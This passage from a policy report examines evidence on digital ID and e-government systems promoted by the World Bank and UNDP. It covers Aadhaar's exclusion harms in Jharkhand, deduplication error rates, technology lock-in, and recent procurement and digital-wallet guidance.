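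Deepak Mishra, who co-directed the World Bank's *World Development Report 2016*, later gave figures similar to Heeks's: about 30 per cent total failures, 50 to 60 per cent partial failures and fewer than 20 per cent successes. The two sets of figures are close enough that they may share sources, so Mishra's may not be independent confirmation.

In *Capturing Technology for Development* (2011), the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group found that only about 30 per cent of the Bank's projects meant to bring communications to poor or underserved people had achieved that aim. Reforms that opened telecoms markets to private companies did much better. These findings concern connections rather than online services, but people need a connection to use a government portal. Even where networks exist, many people stay offline. According to World Bank figures reported by Biometric Update, 84 per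 cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa lived within reach of a 3G signal, but only 22 per cent used mobile internet.

By 2025 more than three quarters of economies had online tax services and electronic payments. This can be consistent with a 35 per cent rate of total failure, because a country can fail more than once before it gets a working system, as Nigeria did with its ID. Governments also drop systems after launch. According to the World Bank, 12 per cent of economies had set up an open government portal since 2022 and 9 per cent had dropped theirs.

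### What UNDP's evaluators found

The strongest recent evidence comes from UNDP (2023), a review by the agency's Independent Evaluation Office of its digital work from 2015 to 2023. The evaluators consulted 410 people, 70 per cent of them from outside UNDP, and did 15 country case studies. Much of the report is complimentary. It credits UNDP with faster civil registration and better voter registers, and says the agency's support kept many public services running during the pandemic.

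They also found that uptake of e-services was "often low". Governments had designed services around their own needs, and their systems often could not exchange data. Local governments, which deal with most of the public, had little part in the work. In the poorest countries, many projects stalled at the demonstration stage. Results were better in middle-income countries, especially when the digital work was part of wider reform.

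The evaluators give no overall figure for uptake because countries mostly lacked ways to track who used the services. Their description of uptake as "often low" is therefore a judgement from interviews and case studies, and it could be wrong by a wide margin in either direction. Still, an internal office had no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness. Two years later, the World Bank asked governments for data on the use of their systems, and only a few could provide strong evidence. Rich countries are not much better. Only a quarter of countries systematically check whether their digital investments achieved the intended results, according to isoclivecivic's *OECD*, a newsletter summary of a 2026 report by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

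The evaluators recommended that UNDP press for the index behind the UN ranking to include the use of e-services, on the grounds that regular figures would guide governments and donors. Neto (2024), in *UNDP support to the digitalisation of public services*, gave the agency's answer to its board. He accepted every recommendation and promised on this one that UNDP would "advocate for enhanced indices". UNDP can do little more, because a different part of the UN runs the survey. Xinhua describes the top countries of 2026 in terms of the same three components as before.

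### Use or only purchase

Agency support clearly helped governments buy systems. As with digital ID, it is hard to tell how much they would have bought anyway, but UNDP's spending alone shows that many ministries built systems with outside money. The support did not reliably lead people to use them. The evidence for this is consistent but thin, because the agencies paid for hundreds of systems without making sure that anyone counted the users.

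The systems that people did use had either a captive group of users or a person to help, which the little-used systems may have lacked. UNDP's evaluators praise eVIN, an Indian system for tracking vaccine stocks, for reducing shortages, and nine other countries have copied it. Its users are health workers who handle the vaccines as part of their job. Rwandans who cannot use Irembo themselves can apply through a local agent. UNDP's *E-Governance* (2022) summarises earlier evaluations, which found that offices combining digital tools with human staff could save people time and money.

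Governments took a harsher approach to getting people to use digital ID, making the number a condition of getting food, phones or pensions. This increased use but excluded some people, and lenders who now try to pay for use could repeat the problem. Jordan has piloted results-based financing, in which a lender releases money as a project meets performance targets, and participants in the Brookings and Co-Develop roundtable thought it promising. If the target were the number of online applications, a ministry would have a reason to improve its website, but also to close the counter where people apply in person.

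## What was known about benefits and exclusion when the model was promoted

When one Indian state tied food rations to Aadhaar, well over a million people lost their rations at some point. How much this counts against the agencies depends on what was known when they promoted the model. The World Bank launched ID4D in mid-2014 and made its $11 billion claim about Aadhaar in January 2016. Results from the first experiment on Aadhaar in a welfare programme came out only in February 2020.

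### Andhra Pradesh: a strong result from a different system

When ID4D began, the best evidence came from a biometric payment system in Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India. It covered pensions and a rural jobs scheme, which pays people for manual work on local projects. Previously, workers travelled to a post office and proved who they were with a paper job card and a passbook. Many left these papers with the local official who recorded their work, and he then ran their accounts. The new system gave people a biometric smartcard, and locally hired bank staff checked their identity and paid them in cash in their own village.

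For *Building State Capacity* (2014), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar randomised the order in which 158 sub-districts, home to about 19 million people, introduced the smartcards. After two years, workers in the sub-districts that went first got their wages 10 days sooner than workers elsewhere, a 29 per cent shorter delay. Households earned 24 per cent more from the jobs scheme, although the government spent no more on it. Leakage in the scheme fell by about a third, the result that the World Bank later cited to defend its $11 billion figure. The time workers saved was alone worth slightly more than the system cost, and at least 90 per cent of users preferred it to the old one.

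The researchers also checked whether some households had lost out and found no evidence of it. Households at every rank, from those that received least to those that received most, did at least as well as households at the same rank in the comparison areas. This is good evidence against widespread exclusion, but it cannot show that nobody lost, because it compares ranks and does not follow the same households from one system to the other.

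All this is weak evidence about Aadhaar. Banerjee (2026) points out in *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look* that the smartcard programme began in 2006, three years before Aadhaar, and used a separate state database. After two years, only about half of payments used smartcards. The state made the rest manually, so people whose card or fingerprint failed could still get their money. Part of the gain had little to do with biometrics. Payments came faster to everyone in villages that switched, with or without a card, probably because people no longer had to travel to collect them. Only the fall in leakage was confined to people with cards.

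In 2014, Muralidharan and colleagues wrote that there was "very limited evidence to support either the enthusiasts or the skeptics" of biometric payments, and they cited a 2011 article by Khera on the danger that technical faults would deny payments to the most vulnerable. Earlier, when India had enrolled close to 200 million people, the Center for Global Development wrote in its foreword to a paper by Zelazny that the uses of Aadhaar were "still at an early stage" and that the lessons, "positive or otherwise", would matter to donors. The Omidyar Network and the Gates Foundation paid for the smartcard experiment, so two of ID4D's later funders had good reason to know both the result and its limits.

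### Jharkhand: what happened when the state required Aadhaar

India's largest welfare programme, the Public Distribution System, sells rice and wheat to poor households through licensed ration shops at a fifth of the market price or less. A dealer who holds back some of the grain can sell it at full price. In August 2016 Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, began giving its dealers fingerprint scanners. Each household had to link an Aadhaar number to its ration card, and a member had to scan a finger at every purchase.

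For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the state to randomise the rollout across 132 sub-districts, of which 87 got the scanners first and 45 got them about nine months later. They surveyed 3,840 households to measure leakage, the difference between the value of the food the government sent to the shops and the value of the food households received. In the 45 sub-districts still without scanners, the government sent food worth 579 rupees a month for each ration card and households received 463 rupees' worth, so 20 per cent leaked. Invented households accounted for little of this, since at most 3 per cent of the cards were fake. In any month about 15 per cent of households got nothing, and most of them were real and wanted their food.

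The scanners did not reduce leakage. The average household received as much food as before, but it made twice as many wasted trips to the shop, and its cost of collecting the food rose by 17 per cent. The share of households that got nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, which the researchers translate into nearly 300,000 people, though the increase is only marginally significant. The harm was much clearer among the 23 per cent of households that had not linked a number to their card at the start, whose chance of getting any food fell by 10 percentage points. These households were poorer and less educated than the others. Poor mobile coverage, which had worried many critics, did not make things worse.

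The scanners could hardly have cut leakage on their own, because the state still sent every shop its full allocation. In July 2017 it began a policy called reconciliation, subtracting from each allocation the grain the dealer should still have had according to digital records going back to the day his scanner arrived. If a dealer had received 100 sacks a month for eight months and handed out 85 a month, the records would show 120 sacks in his store, and the state would send him none the next month. If he had already sold those sacks, his customers would go without.

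In the sub-districts that had used scanners for 11 months, the value of grain sent to the shops fell by 37 per cent in the first month of reconciliation. Two thirds of this was a fall in leakage, and the other third was food that households no longer received. Over the four months the policy lasted, each accounted for about half. The state suspended it after dealers and customers protested. Reconciliation started everywhere at once, so this evidence comes from a before-and-after comparison, not from the experiment. But sugar, salt and kerosene, which the policy did not cover, showed no similar drop, so other causes are unlikely.

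Corruption did fall for a while. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million people lost their rations at some point, or between one in ten and one in eight of the 15.1 million beneficiaries their sample represents. About 300,000 lost them because of the fingerprint requirement and the rest because of reconciliation.

The state also deleted 144,161 ration cards in the study districts between October 2016 and May 2018, 6 per cent of the total, and was far more likely to delete cards that weren't linked to Aadhaar. The government called the deleted cards fake. The researchers looked for the households behind 213 deleted cards in their sample and found only 26 fakes, according to The Wire, so about 88 per cent belonged to real households. Their check didn't establish that all of these households were eligible, but Drèze, Khera and Somanchi think few were ineligible, because most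 of rural Jharkhand qualifies. Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old whose family had lost its card, died in September 2017. Neighbours and activists said she had been asking for rice, while the government blamed malaria.

### Pain without gain, or a badly managed change

Muralidharan and colleagues blame most of the harm on how Jharkhand made the change. The state gave people whose ID numbers were not linked no effective manual alternative, and it held dealers to account for grain that many no longer had. The researchers' main evidence is an estimate of what reconciliation would have done if dealers had started with a "clean slate", without having to account for past balances. When reconciliation began, shops randomly assigned to get scanners early had an average of 7,715 kg of undistributed grain on record, and those assigned to get them late had 3,346 kg. In the first month, the value of the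 food that households received fell by 62 rupees in the early areas and 20 rupees in the late ones. Extending a straight line through those two points to a balance of zero gives a gain of about 12 rupees. The researchers' fuller model gives a gain of 7 rupees, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and a 77 per cent fall in leakage.

This estimate assumes that nine extra months with a scanner mattered only because they made the recorded balance larger. It would be wrong if, for example, dealers with more practice had also become better at cheating the machine. Drèze and colleagues called the estimate "very speculative". It is better than a guess, because the difference in balances came from random assignment, but no state had tried the policy it describes.

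Drèze and colleagues see the fingerprint rule, the mass cancellation of cards, and reconciliation as a series of disasters. Their phrase for the fingerprint rule, "pain without gain", comes from a December 2017 article by Drèze, Khera, Somanchi and Nazar Khalid, based on a survey of 890 households in 32 villages. The two sides agree about the fingerprint rule, since the larger experiment found the same thing. They disagree about reconciliation. Drèze and colleagues describe it as a one-off recovery of old losses, half of it from the poor, and add that leakage was above its earlier trend by the fourth month.

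Drèze and colleagues also argue that fingerprints were the wrong tool. Survey estimates had put leakage in Jharkhand at 80 to 85 per cent in the early 2000s. It fell to about 20 per cent by early 2017, before most of these reforms, as more people got ration cards and learned what they were owed, and as the state computerised its records. In one common fraud that remained, dealers kept part of each family's ration, which a fingerprint check cannot detect. Reconciliation could even make a cooperative dealer less willing to help his customers. Before it, he might give rice to a widow whose worn fingerprints the scanner rejected, because the rice cost him nothing. Afterwards the state would deduct that rice from his next delivery.

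Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar conceded in their reply, *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, that their newspaper summaries should have separated the experimental result from the before-and-after one. They also agreed that reconciliation does not need a live fingerprint check, but maintained that leakage had fallen. Dealers who got scanners early expected the bribe for a new shop licence to drop by 72 per cent, which makes sense if they thought they would soon be able to steal less. The researchers attributed the contrast with Andhra Pradesh to politics, since that state had set out to improve things for recipients and Jharkhand had set out to save money. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) answered in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that a brief reduction in leakage was no achievement if the reform collapsed within weeks, and that Jharkhand's government was unlikely to become more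 sensitive to its poor.

Drèze and colleagues seem right about what happened, because nobody has documented a lasting gain in Jharkhand. The other side has a good case that the harm was avoidable. Krishna, a district of Andhra Pradesh, used Aadhaar in the same food programme but offered several fallbacks, and researchers found few reports of people there losing food because of Aadhaar. But if the outcome depends on whether a government cares more about recipients or about savings, then advertising Aadhaar for its savings, as the World Bank did, is likely to attract governments that, like Jharkhand's, care more about savings.

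### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Jharkhand brought reconciliation back in August 2018, when more than 99 per cent of ration cards had an Aadhaar link. A new survey there, again matched with shipments to the shops, would have been close to the test both sides needed. If leakage had stayed well below 20 per cent and no more households were going without food than before the scanners, the trouble in 2017 would have been largely transitional. If many households with linked cards were still getting nothing, the fingerprint check itself would be the likelier cause. The study's journal version, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), gives the same estimate of 1.5 to 2 million and the same diagnosis.

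That survey would still not show whether fingerprints added anything. To test that, a state could randomly assign areas to fingerprint checks, smartcards or a plain digital record of sales, with a clean slate and a manual fallback in all of them. If leakage fell equally everywhere, there would be no case for collecting fingerprints in this programme. Muralidharan and colleagues also recommend regularly phoning a random sample of households to ask whether they got their food, a cheap check that would probably have exposed the failure of July 2017 within weeks.

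### A billion people and a very small error rate

Surveys of ration-card holders say little about people who never got an Aadhaar number. Some of them may have failed at deduplication. For India's present population of about 1.4 billion, the number of comparisons is:

1.4 billion × 1.4 billion / 2 ≈ 10¹⁸

Suppose the system wrongly matches two different people only once in a trillion comparisons. The expected number of false matches is then

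10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁶

or about a million people who look like someone already on file. Because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the population, a country with a tenth of India's population would expect only a hundredth as many false matches, about 10,000.

The errors are harder to deal with than the computing for the 10¹⁸ comparisons, which looks manageable, although Banerjee presents it as a problem that extra hardware cannot remove. By March 2015 the system was making over 700 trillion matches a day, according to Biometric Update's *Indian government conducts ongoing analysis of biometric identity database*, and at that rate it would get through 10¹⁸ in about four years.

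The biometrics committee of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, warned about scale in 2009. Its *Biometrics Design Standards For UID Applications* noted that the best systems had reached 99 per cent accuracy on databases of up to 50 million people, but that accuracy at a billion "has not been adequately analyzed". The committee expected at least 95 per cent if operators took good fingerprints, and a steep drop if they were careless. A pilot the next year used two sets of 20,000 biometrics, according to *How UIDAI goofed up pilot test results*, a critical article in Moneylife.

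Real data became available once India had enrolled 84 million people. Nadhamuni, then UIDAI's head of technology, reported a 0.057 per cent chance that a new person would falsely match someone on file. In *Biometric identification*, a paper for the Centre for Internet and Society, Mathews divided that rate by the 84 million records and got just under 7 in a trillion per comparison, in line with the figure that Gelb and Metz cite. This was six times the rate that the scanners' specifications implied. Mathews calculated that enrolling 1.2 billion people could produce up to 4.9 million false matches, which would become more frequent as enrolment went on. Among the first 10 million people enrolled, about 340 of 50,000 matches would be false. Among the last 10 million, about 82,000 of 131,000 would be, so most of the matches that staff checked would involve honest people.

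The calculation seems to have been about right. By March 2019 UIDAI had issued 8.9 million numbers, after manual deduplication, to people its software had not cleared. Some of them may have had poor scans, so the figure is not a count of false matches, but it is of the same order as Mathews's estimate. Human review therefore prevented millions of wrong rejections. The number of other people who gave up is unknown.

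### The figure that auditors could not check

The 8.9 million comes from *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*, a report by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India that reached Parliament in April 2022. The auditors had asked about UIDAI's best-known statistic, its own figure of 99.9 per cent accuracy for deduplication. If the other 0.1 per cent applies to the 1.29 billion numbers issued by March 2021, there were about 1.3 million errors. UIDAI had cancelled about 475,000 duplicates by November 2019, a small share of all the numbers issued, but this counts only the duplicates it had found. It did not tell the auditors when it had issued the duplicates or how long they lasted before cancellation. It had also issued about 115 million numbers to children under five without taking fingerprints or iris scans, so biometrics could not show that those numbers were unique.

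According to Banerjee, the accuracy claim mattered in court too, because the Supreme Court relied heavily on it when it upheld Aadhaar in 2018.

The auditors learned even less about authentication, the check that determines whether someone gets their food. India's finance ministry had published failure rates for 2016–17 of 49 per cent in Jharkhand, 37 per cent in Rajasthan, 6 per cent in Gujarat and 5 per cent in Krishna district. UIDAI told the auditors that 74–76 per cent of fingerprint transactions succeeded in 2019–20, up from 70–72 per cent three years earlier, but gave them no basis for the figures. People can try again, so far fewer than a quarter of them would have gone away with nothing. UIDAI had not analysed the causes of failure by state, because it received no location data. Some failures probably stemmed from enrolment, when operators could accept poor fingerprints after four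 failed attempts rather than turn the person away. People had to pay a fee to replace them with better prints later.

### What the agencies could have known, and when

| Date | What promoters did or said | What the evidence showed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2014 | The World Bank launched ID4D | Smartcards had cut leakage in Andhra Pradesh; there was no experiment on Aadhaar |
| January 2016 | The Bank claimed that Aadhaar could save $11 billion a year | The Bank called the evidence on digital ID "still largely anecdotal" on the same page |
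| 2017 | The Bank's chief economist and its vice-president for Africa praised Aadhaar | Official failure rates ran from 5% to 49%; a survey of 890 households, published in December, found pain without gain |
| February 2021 | The second edition of the Principles listed exclusion as a risk | The Jharkhand results had been public for a year |
| August 2023 | G20 ministers, under India's presidency, agreed on a description of digital public infrastructure | India's auditor had reported 16 months earlier that UIDAI withheld data on duplicates |

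The agencies' position in 2014 is defensible, because they had one excellent result and honest caveats from the people who produced it. What senior Bank officials said in 2017 is harder to defend, because India's own government was then publishing failure rates of up to 49 per cent. A fair excuse is that good evidence takes time. The Jharkhand survey ended in late 2017, and its results came out more than two years later. Meanwhile, the share of India's ration shops with scanners rose from 23 per cent in July 2016 to 54 per cent in December 2017. But the agencies were advising other countries, most of which did not yet require a fingerprint to collect food and had time to wait for the results.

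Even without an experiment, it was foreseeable that a strict fingerprint rule would turn away people with worn fingers or unlinked cards. Drèze and Khera (2016), in *Aadhaar Bill and government benefits*, discussed the risk of exclusion three months before Jharkhand handed out its first scanners, and Andhra Pradesh had already shown that a manual fallback could work. Visiting a couple of hundred households first could also have shown Jharkhand that most of the cards it was cancelling belonged to real people.

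Finding out who would lose when the state squeezed the dealers did require a trial, because in theory it could be either the dealers or their customers. A dealer who needs a customer's fingerprint to get next month's grain has a reason to treat the customer well. But customers know that if they refuse to sign, there will be less grain next month, and in Jharkhand they did sign for more than they received. A trial of reconciliation in a few sub-districts would have shown who lost before the state applied it to everyone.

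The rate of false matches could be measured only at scale, because manufacturers' specifications understated it and a pilot with 40,000 sets of biometrics was too small to measure an error of a few in a trillion. The 84 million people already enrolled in early 2012, two years before ID4D began, were enough to show it. In January 2012, UIDAI (2012) announced that its system had proven "reliable, accurate and scalable".

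## How far the promoted designs could be changed later

Some faults in an identity system appear only at scale, as Aadhaar's false matches did, so it matters whether a country can still fix the design after finding them. Economists have debated the general question since the 1980s under the name of lock-in, where switching to a better design costs so much that the existing one stays.

### How a worse design can win

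In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur modelled a choice between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. He found that an economy can settle on one of them by accident, even if it is not the better one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it.

Suppose that twenty countries choose one after another between two ID designs. Design A is worth 10 to a country and design B is worth 14. Each gains 1 for every earlier adopter, because engineers know it better and its software has fewer faults. Left alone, the first country picks B, and so does everyone after it. Now suppose that an agency persuades the first five to take A. The sixth country compares

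A: 10 + 5 = 15

B: 14 + 0 = 14

and picks A. The seventh compares 16 with 14, and the gap keeps growing. If all twenty had taken B from the start, each would have been better off by 4, or 80 between them.

The agency could do this cheaply by offering the first country a little over 4 to take A, the next a little over 3, and so on, or about 10 in all. If it stopped after three adoptions of A, the fourth country would compare 13 with 14 and choose B. After five adoptions, the later countries cannot correct the outcome by themselves. Even if all fifteen agreed to take B, each would end up 1 worse off than with A, because they would lose the benefit of the first five countries' experience. The first five would have to switch too, and they have already built their systems.

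In the earlier version of the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), nobody promotes either technology, and small chance events decide which one gets ahead. With digital ID, an agency's endorsement can decide this instead.

EH.Net's *Path Dependence*, an encyclopaedia entry on economic history, gives the example of railway track, where a gauge is worth more to a railway if the connecting lines use it. National ID systems have less need to match, since Kenya's number works equally well whatever Nigeria does. Countries mostly share software, trained engineers and advice. The railway example fits institutions within one country much better, because once the tax office and the banks use a number, a welfare ministry that wants to compare its records with theirs has a good reason to use it too.

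### The main objection

Two other economists, Liebowitz and Margolis, doubt in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that harmful lock-in happens often. They argue that an early choice can last for decades and do no harm, and that a choice that turns out badly isn't inefficient if nobody could have known better. They see a real failure only when a better option was available and people knew about it when they chose.

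They think such failures are rare because someone who knows that B is better can profit by saying so. The owner of B could pay the first adopters to take it and earn the money back from later ones. They calculate that, in a similar example of Arthur's with 100 adopters, the owner of the better option could spend up to 2,090 to attract adopters, while the owner of the worse one could spend up to 1,450.

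They also reject a common example of lock-in, the victory of VHS over Betamax in home video. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS tapes ran longer, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months of its American launch. So Betamax's head start did not stop buyers from choosing the format they preferred.

The objection works well for video recorders but less well for identity systems. Nobody owns the idea of giving people a separate identifier for each service, so nobody can profit from subsidising it. People who bought video recorders also chose for themselves, whereas a ministry chooses an ID system and a widow whose fingerprints are not recognised suffers the consequences. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their conclusion to private markets and write that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

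Their test is still fair to apply to the agencies. Under it, Aadhaar's false matches are excusable because nobody could have measured their rate in 2009, but Jharkhand's fingerprint rule is not, because a manual fallback was a known alternative.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that governments can easily change a technology early on but tend not to know enough about its harms then to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives a political reason, that interest groups have by then formed around the technology and obstruct control.

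Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge wanted governments to keep several options open, choose technologies that tolerate mistakes, and limit how far any one technology becomes entrenched, instead of relying on better prediction. A system of many small units leaves more choices open than one that depends on a few very large ones.

By that standard, a country with six separate registers is better off than a country with one. But the agencies promoted foundational ID because six registers cost too much. Keeping a system easy to correct means paying for some of the duplication the agencies wanted to remove, and nobody seems to have worked out how much is worth paying for.

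The dilemma fits digital ID only in part. It fits better for harms that depend on how many services end up using an ID number, because no pilot can show how many will. It does not explain Jharkhand's mistake, which was foreseeable.

### Suppliers and data formats

In 2012, South Africa's social security agency gave one company, Cash Paymaster Services, an exclusive contract to pay all its grants, using smart cards with a fingerprint check. The company ran 10,000 pay points, and its sister companies sold loans and phone credit to grant recipients and deducted the payments from their grants. The Constitutional Court found the contract unconstitutional because the agency had awarded it irregularly, but then let it continue because the agency could not pay people without the company. *Marketizing the digital state*, a collection of posts from the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, reports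 that the agency moved payments to the Post Office in 2018. The number of pay points fell to 1,740, and people in rural areas had to pay for longer journeys.

South Africa did get out of the contract, six years after signing it, but its poorest citizens bore much of the burden. The agency had lost the ability to do the work itself, and owning the software would not have restored it.

Britain left its Verify service more easily, because Verify gave nobody a permanent number and departments had little to undo. The service went live in 2016, and the government accredited seven companies to check people's identities for online services. Almost all of them withdrew, and by 2021 the government was replacing Verify after spending over £200 million on it. Only 29 per cent of people claiming Universal Credit, the main welfare benefit, had been able to use it. Nigeria also shelved its second scheme,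 after enrolling 52.6 million people. How easily a country can drop a system seems to depend less on the money spent or the number of people enrolled than on whether payments would stop without it.

Data formats can make it hard to change supplier, though a careful buyer can mostly avoid this. One company's software may be unable to read fingerprint templates made by another's. A government that kept only the templates might have to call everyone back to enrol again, while one that kept the original images can have new templates made from them. But stolen images do more damage than stolen templates, so a design that makes it easier to change supplier can be worse for privacy.

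India seems to have handled suppliers and formats well. Banerjee reports that its identity authority, UIDAI, splits the matching work among three contractors and brought in a new AI-based platform in 2026 without having to enrol the population again. The agencies are therefore largely right that good contracts and open standards can prevent lock-in to suppliers and formats, at least for a government with enough skilled staff to enforce them.

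### Aadhaar's single number

The ID number is much harder to replace than the software. Banerjee traces the difficulty to India's design choice, between 2009 and 2016, to reuse one permanent biometric identifier across banking, telecoms, tax and welfare. Someone with access to four databases that share a number can join any of six pairs of them, and fifty databases give 1,225 pairs.

Banerjee prefers a narrower identifier tied to one purpose. One way to do this is to give each service a different token for the same person and let only the identity authority link the tokens. A country can do this fairly cheaply at the start. To convert later, the authority would have to issue a token for every person in every service, and every bank, phone company and ministry would have to replace the number in its records. These organisations would then have to rebuild the links they legitimately need, such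 as the one that sends a subsidy to the right bank account. They would also have to delete the old numbers, and nobody could check that every copy was gone.

India tried a partial fix in 2018, when more than a billion people already had Aadhaar numbers. UIDAI introduced a temporary "virtual ID" that people could give out instead of their number, and gave some organisations tokens. Banks and the tax office kept using the number itself. Later that year the Supreme Court ruled against private use of Aadhaar, but in 2019 Parliament let banks and phone companies use it again with the customer's consent.

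Some people see this structure as a strength. In *Digital public infrastructure*, a paper on a World Bank site, Sankritik compares successful systems, including Aadhaar, to an hourglass. A few core standards form the narrow waist, with many applications above and many technologies below. But the applications and technologies can change only because the standards stay the same, which explains well why India could replace its matching software but would struggle to replace the Aadhaar number.

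India's single number is not strictly irreversible. As Liebowitz and Margolis might point out, the government, unlike a market, could order everyone to switch on the same day. But a state that uses the number to catch tax evaders and remove people from welfare lists has little reason to give that order.

Exclusion from services is easier to stop than the linking of personal records. Jharkhand suspended its policy of docking dealers' grain after four months, and any state can tell its shops to accept a signature when a fingerprint fails. Changing these rules ends the harm, though it doesn't make up for the hunger people have already suffered. But a company that has already joined someone's bank and phone records still has them after the law changes. The critics' word "irreversible" therefore seems about right for a number shared across many services, but too strong for the rules about who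 must show it.

### Schemes that courts stopped

A law can make a design hard to change unless a court strikes the law down. Jamaica's first national ID law, passed in 2017, made enrolment compulsory and penalised people who refused. The Inter-American Development Bank was lending money for the system. In April 2019, before mass enrolment had begun, the Supreme Court struck down the whole law for violating constitutional rights, including privacy. The chief justice drew on the dissent in India's 2018 Aadhaar case, in which one of the five judges had found the scheme unconstitutional. In 2021, Jamaica's parliament passed a new law that made enrolment voluntary.

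Court rulings on digital ID schemes in Jamaica, Kenya and India changed the schemes less the further their rollout had progressed, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts. Jamaica's judges ruled before mass enrolment and changed the most important feature of the scheme. Kenya's judges ruled after enrolment but before many services relied on the ID number, and the government went on to build a similar system, Maisha Namba. In India, more than a billion people had enrolled by the time of the ruling, and four of the five judges upheld most of the scheme. Three cases cannot establish a pattern, though, and the judges were applying different constitutions to different laws.

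Institutions usually outlast the laws and the systems. Governments in Jamaica, Kenya and Britain all introduced replacements. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice argues that Britain's replacement still relies on the idea of a market of private companies standing between people and public services. An identity authority also has staff and a budget to protect, and Ethiopia's now has an export business as well, so people inside it are less likely to propose a different design.

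Macdonald (2026), in *Tariq Malik says countries should export DPI mistakes, not just expertise*, reports that Malik, a former head of Pakistan's identity authority, wants countries to be more open about what went wrong. He would judge these systems by governance, redress and local control rather than by their scale at launch. Jamaica's four-year delay looks like a failure if judged by enrolment, but by Malik's criteria it was probably an improvement.

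### MOSIP: free code, shared architecture

MOSIP, the free identity platform from Bangalore, is the most serious attempt to deal with supplier lock-in. A country that adopts it holds its own copy of the code. It can buy scanners from one firm and deduplication software from another, because MOSIP's makers publish the specifications for connecting the parts. If the firm that assembled the system goes bankrupt or doubles its price, another can take over without starting over. A similar platform would have put South Africa's agency in a stronger position, although it would not have provided the 10,000 pay points.

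The same platform can also spread one architecture. The 29 countries working with it each start from much the same plan, with a central register, a unique number, and a biometric comparison with everyone already enrolled. Every country that joins adds to the supply of trained engineers and compatible devices, the extra 1 per adopter in the example above. A design without a central biometric store would have to compete with that supply. A security flaw in the common code could affect many countries at once, though they would also share the fix.

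Whether this makes things worse depends on what those countries would have built otherwise. Commercial vendors were already selling similar systems, so most of the 29 would probably have bought a central system anyway, with less control over the code and perhaps fewer privacy features. MOSIP can give a service a token in place of the permanent number, a protection that India had to add later. The token helps only if a government requires services to use it from the start.

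### The agencies' own corrections

The agencies have responded to some of these problems. In September 2024, UNDP and the UN's technology envoy published a safeguards framework for digital public infrastructure. Its principles cover every stage of a system's life, from planning to daily operation. Under them, governments should avoid exclusion, give people a way to get errors corrected, and adapt their systems as evidence comes in. The framework goes further than the Principles on Identification because it makes changes after launch part of governments' responsibilities, but it is also voluntary.

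The World Bank's *Technical Procurement Guidance for DPI and Integral Digital Services*, released in May 2026, distinguishes vendor lock-in (dependence on a supplier) from product lock-in (dependence on a platform, whoever supplies it). MOSIP reduces dependence on suppliers but may increase dependence on a platform. The guidance recommends contract clauses on data ownership, access to source code, documentation, export in open formats and the right to audit. It warns that a contract that treats citizens' data as the vendor's property can lock a government out of its own records.

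They also separate choices that are fairly easy to reverse, such as hosting and tools, from those that are hard to reverse, such as "identity frameworks, data models, and core security controls." They advise borrowers to assess reversibility at each stage of procurement and write down the trade-offs. An earlier ID4D procurement guide had stressed open standards as the way to keep systems flexible. The new advice, which came twelve years after ID4D began, is much closer to the critics' concern.

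It has several weaknesses, however.

- The guidance is not mandatory, even for projects that the Bank pays for.
- It applies to purchases. By the time a government writes a tender, it has usually decided already that every service will share one number.
- The suggested scoring gives a bidder's plan for handing over the system 10 to 15 per cent of the technical marks. A bidder with no usable plan and full marks elsewhere would still score 85 to 90 per cent.
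- Buyers should consider public cloud services before anything else, yet the authors also warn that heavy reliance on one cloud provider's services is difficult to reverse.
- Buying a system in separate modules gives the most freedom to replace suppliers, but requires staff who can manage several firms at once. Poorer governments often lack them, so the Bank suggests hiring independent architects and paying for technical help.

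Biometric Update's *World Bank unveils DPI procurement guide for more integrated digital services* reports that the guide covers systems at risk of collapse when project money runs out. A borrower in that position cannot afford to keep its system, which is the opposite problem from lock-in.

The Bank's advice on architecture is also changing. It now promotes digital wallets, phone apps that hold signed credentials such as an ID or a licence. A shop or clinic can check the signature without contacting a central database each time. In *ID Wallet & VCs*, a World Bank presentation to the ID4Africa meeting, Eichholtzer (2026) calls this "a new paradigm" and says that central systems become bottlenecks. Eichholtzer adds that people in the older arrangement are subjects of the system and do not hold their own data. Privacy campaigners had made a similar point for years.

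A digital wallet can reduce the record of where people have used their ID, but the central register and its biometrics stay. Someone still has to issue the credential, and in most countries that will be the authority that runs the register.

Wallets could also exclude people in a new way, because they need a phone. In slides from 2026, the World Bank reports that it supports wallets in at least 25 countries, and that in 14 countries women are significantly less likely than men to own or use a digital ID. In Vietnam, 70 per cent of people own a digital ID but under 20 per cent have used it. *Digital Wallets*, the Bank's guidance on national wallets by Tullis, Black and Cooper, advises starting with uses that solve real problems. Business Today's *World Bank warns against mandatory digital wallets* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bank cautioned governments against making smartphone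 wallets compulsory for essential services and told them to keep other means of access.

This warning is better timed than most of the earlier ones, because some of those 25 countries are still designing their wallets. Nigeria disregarded similar advice about its ID number. Wallets may be an easier case, because most governments still have the counters and paper documents that a wallet would replace, and keeping them costs less than bringing them back. But closing counters is one of the main ways digital services save money, so finance ministries will be tempted to do it early.

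## The AI systems that agencies are backing now

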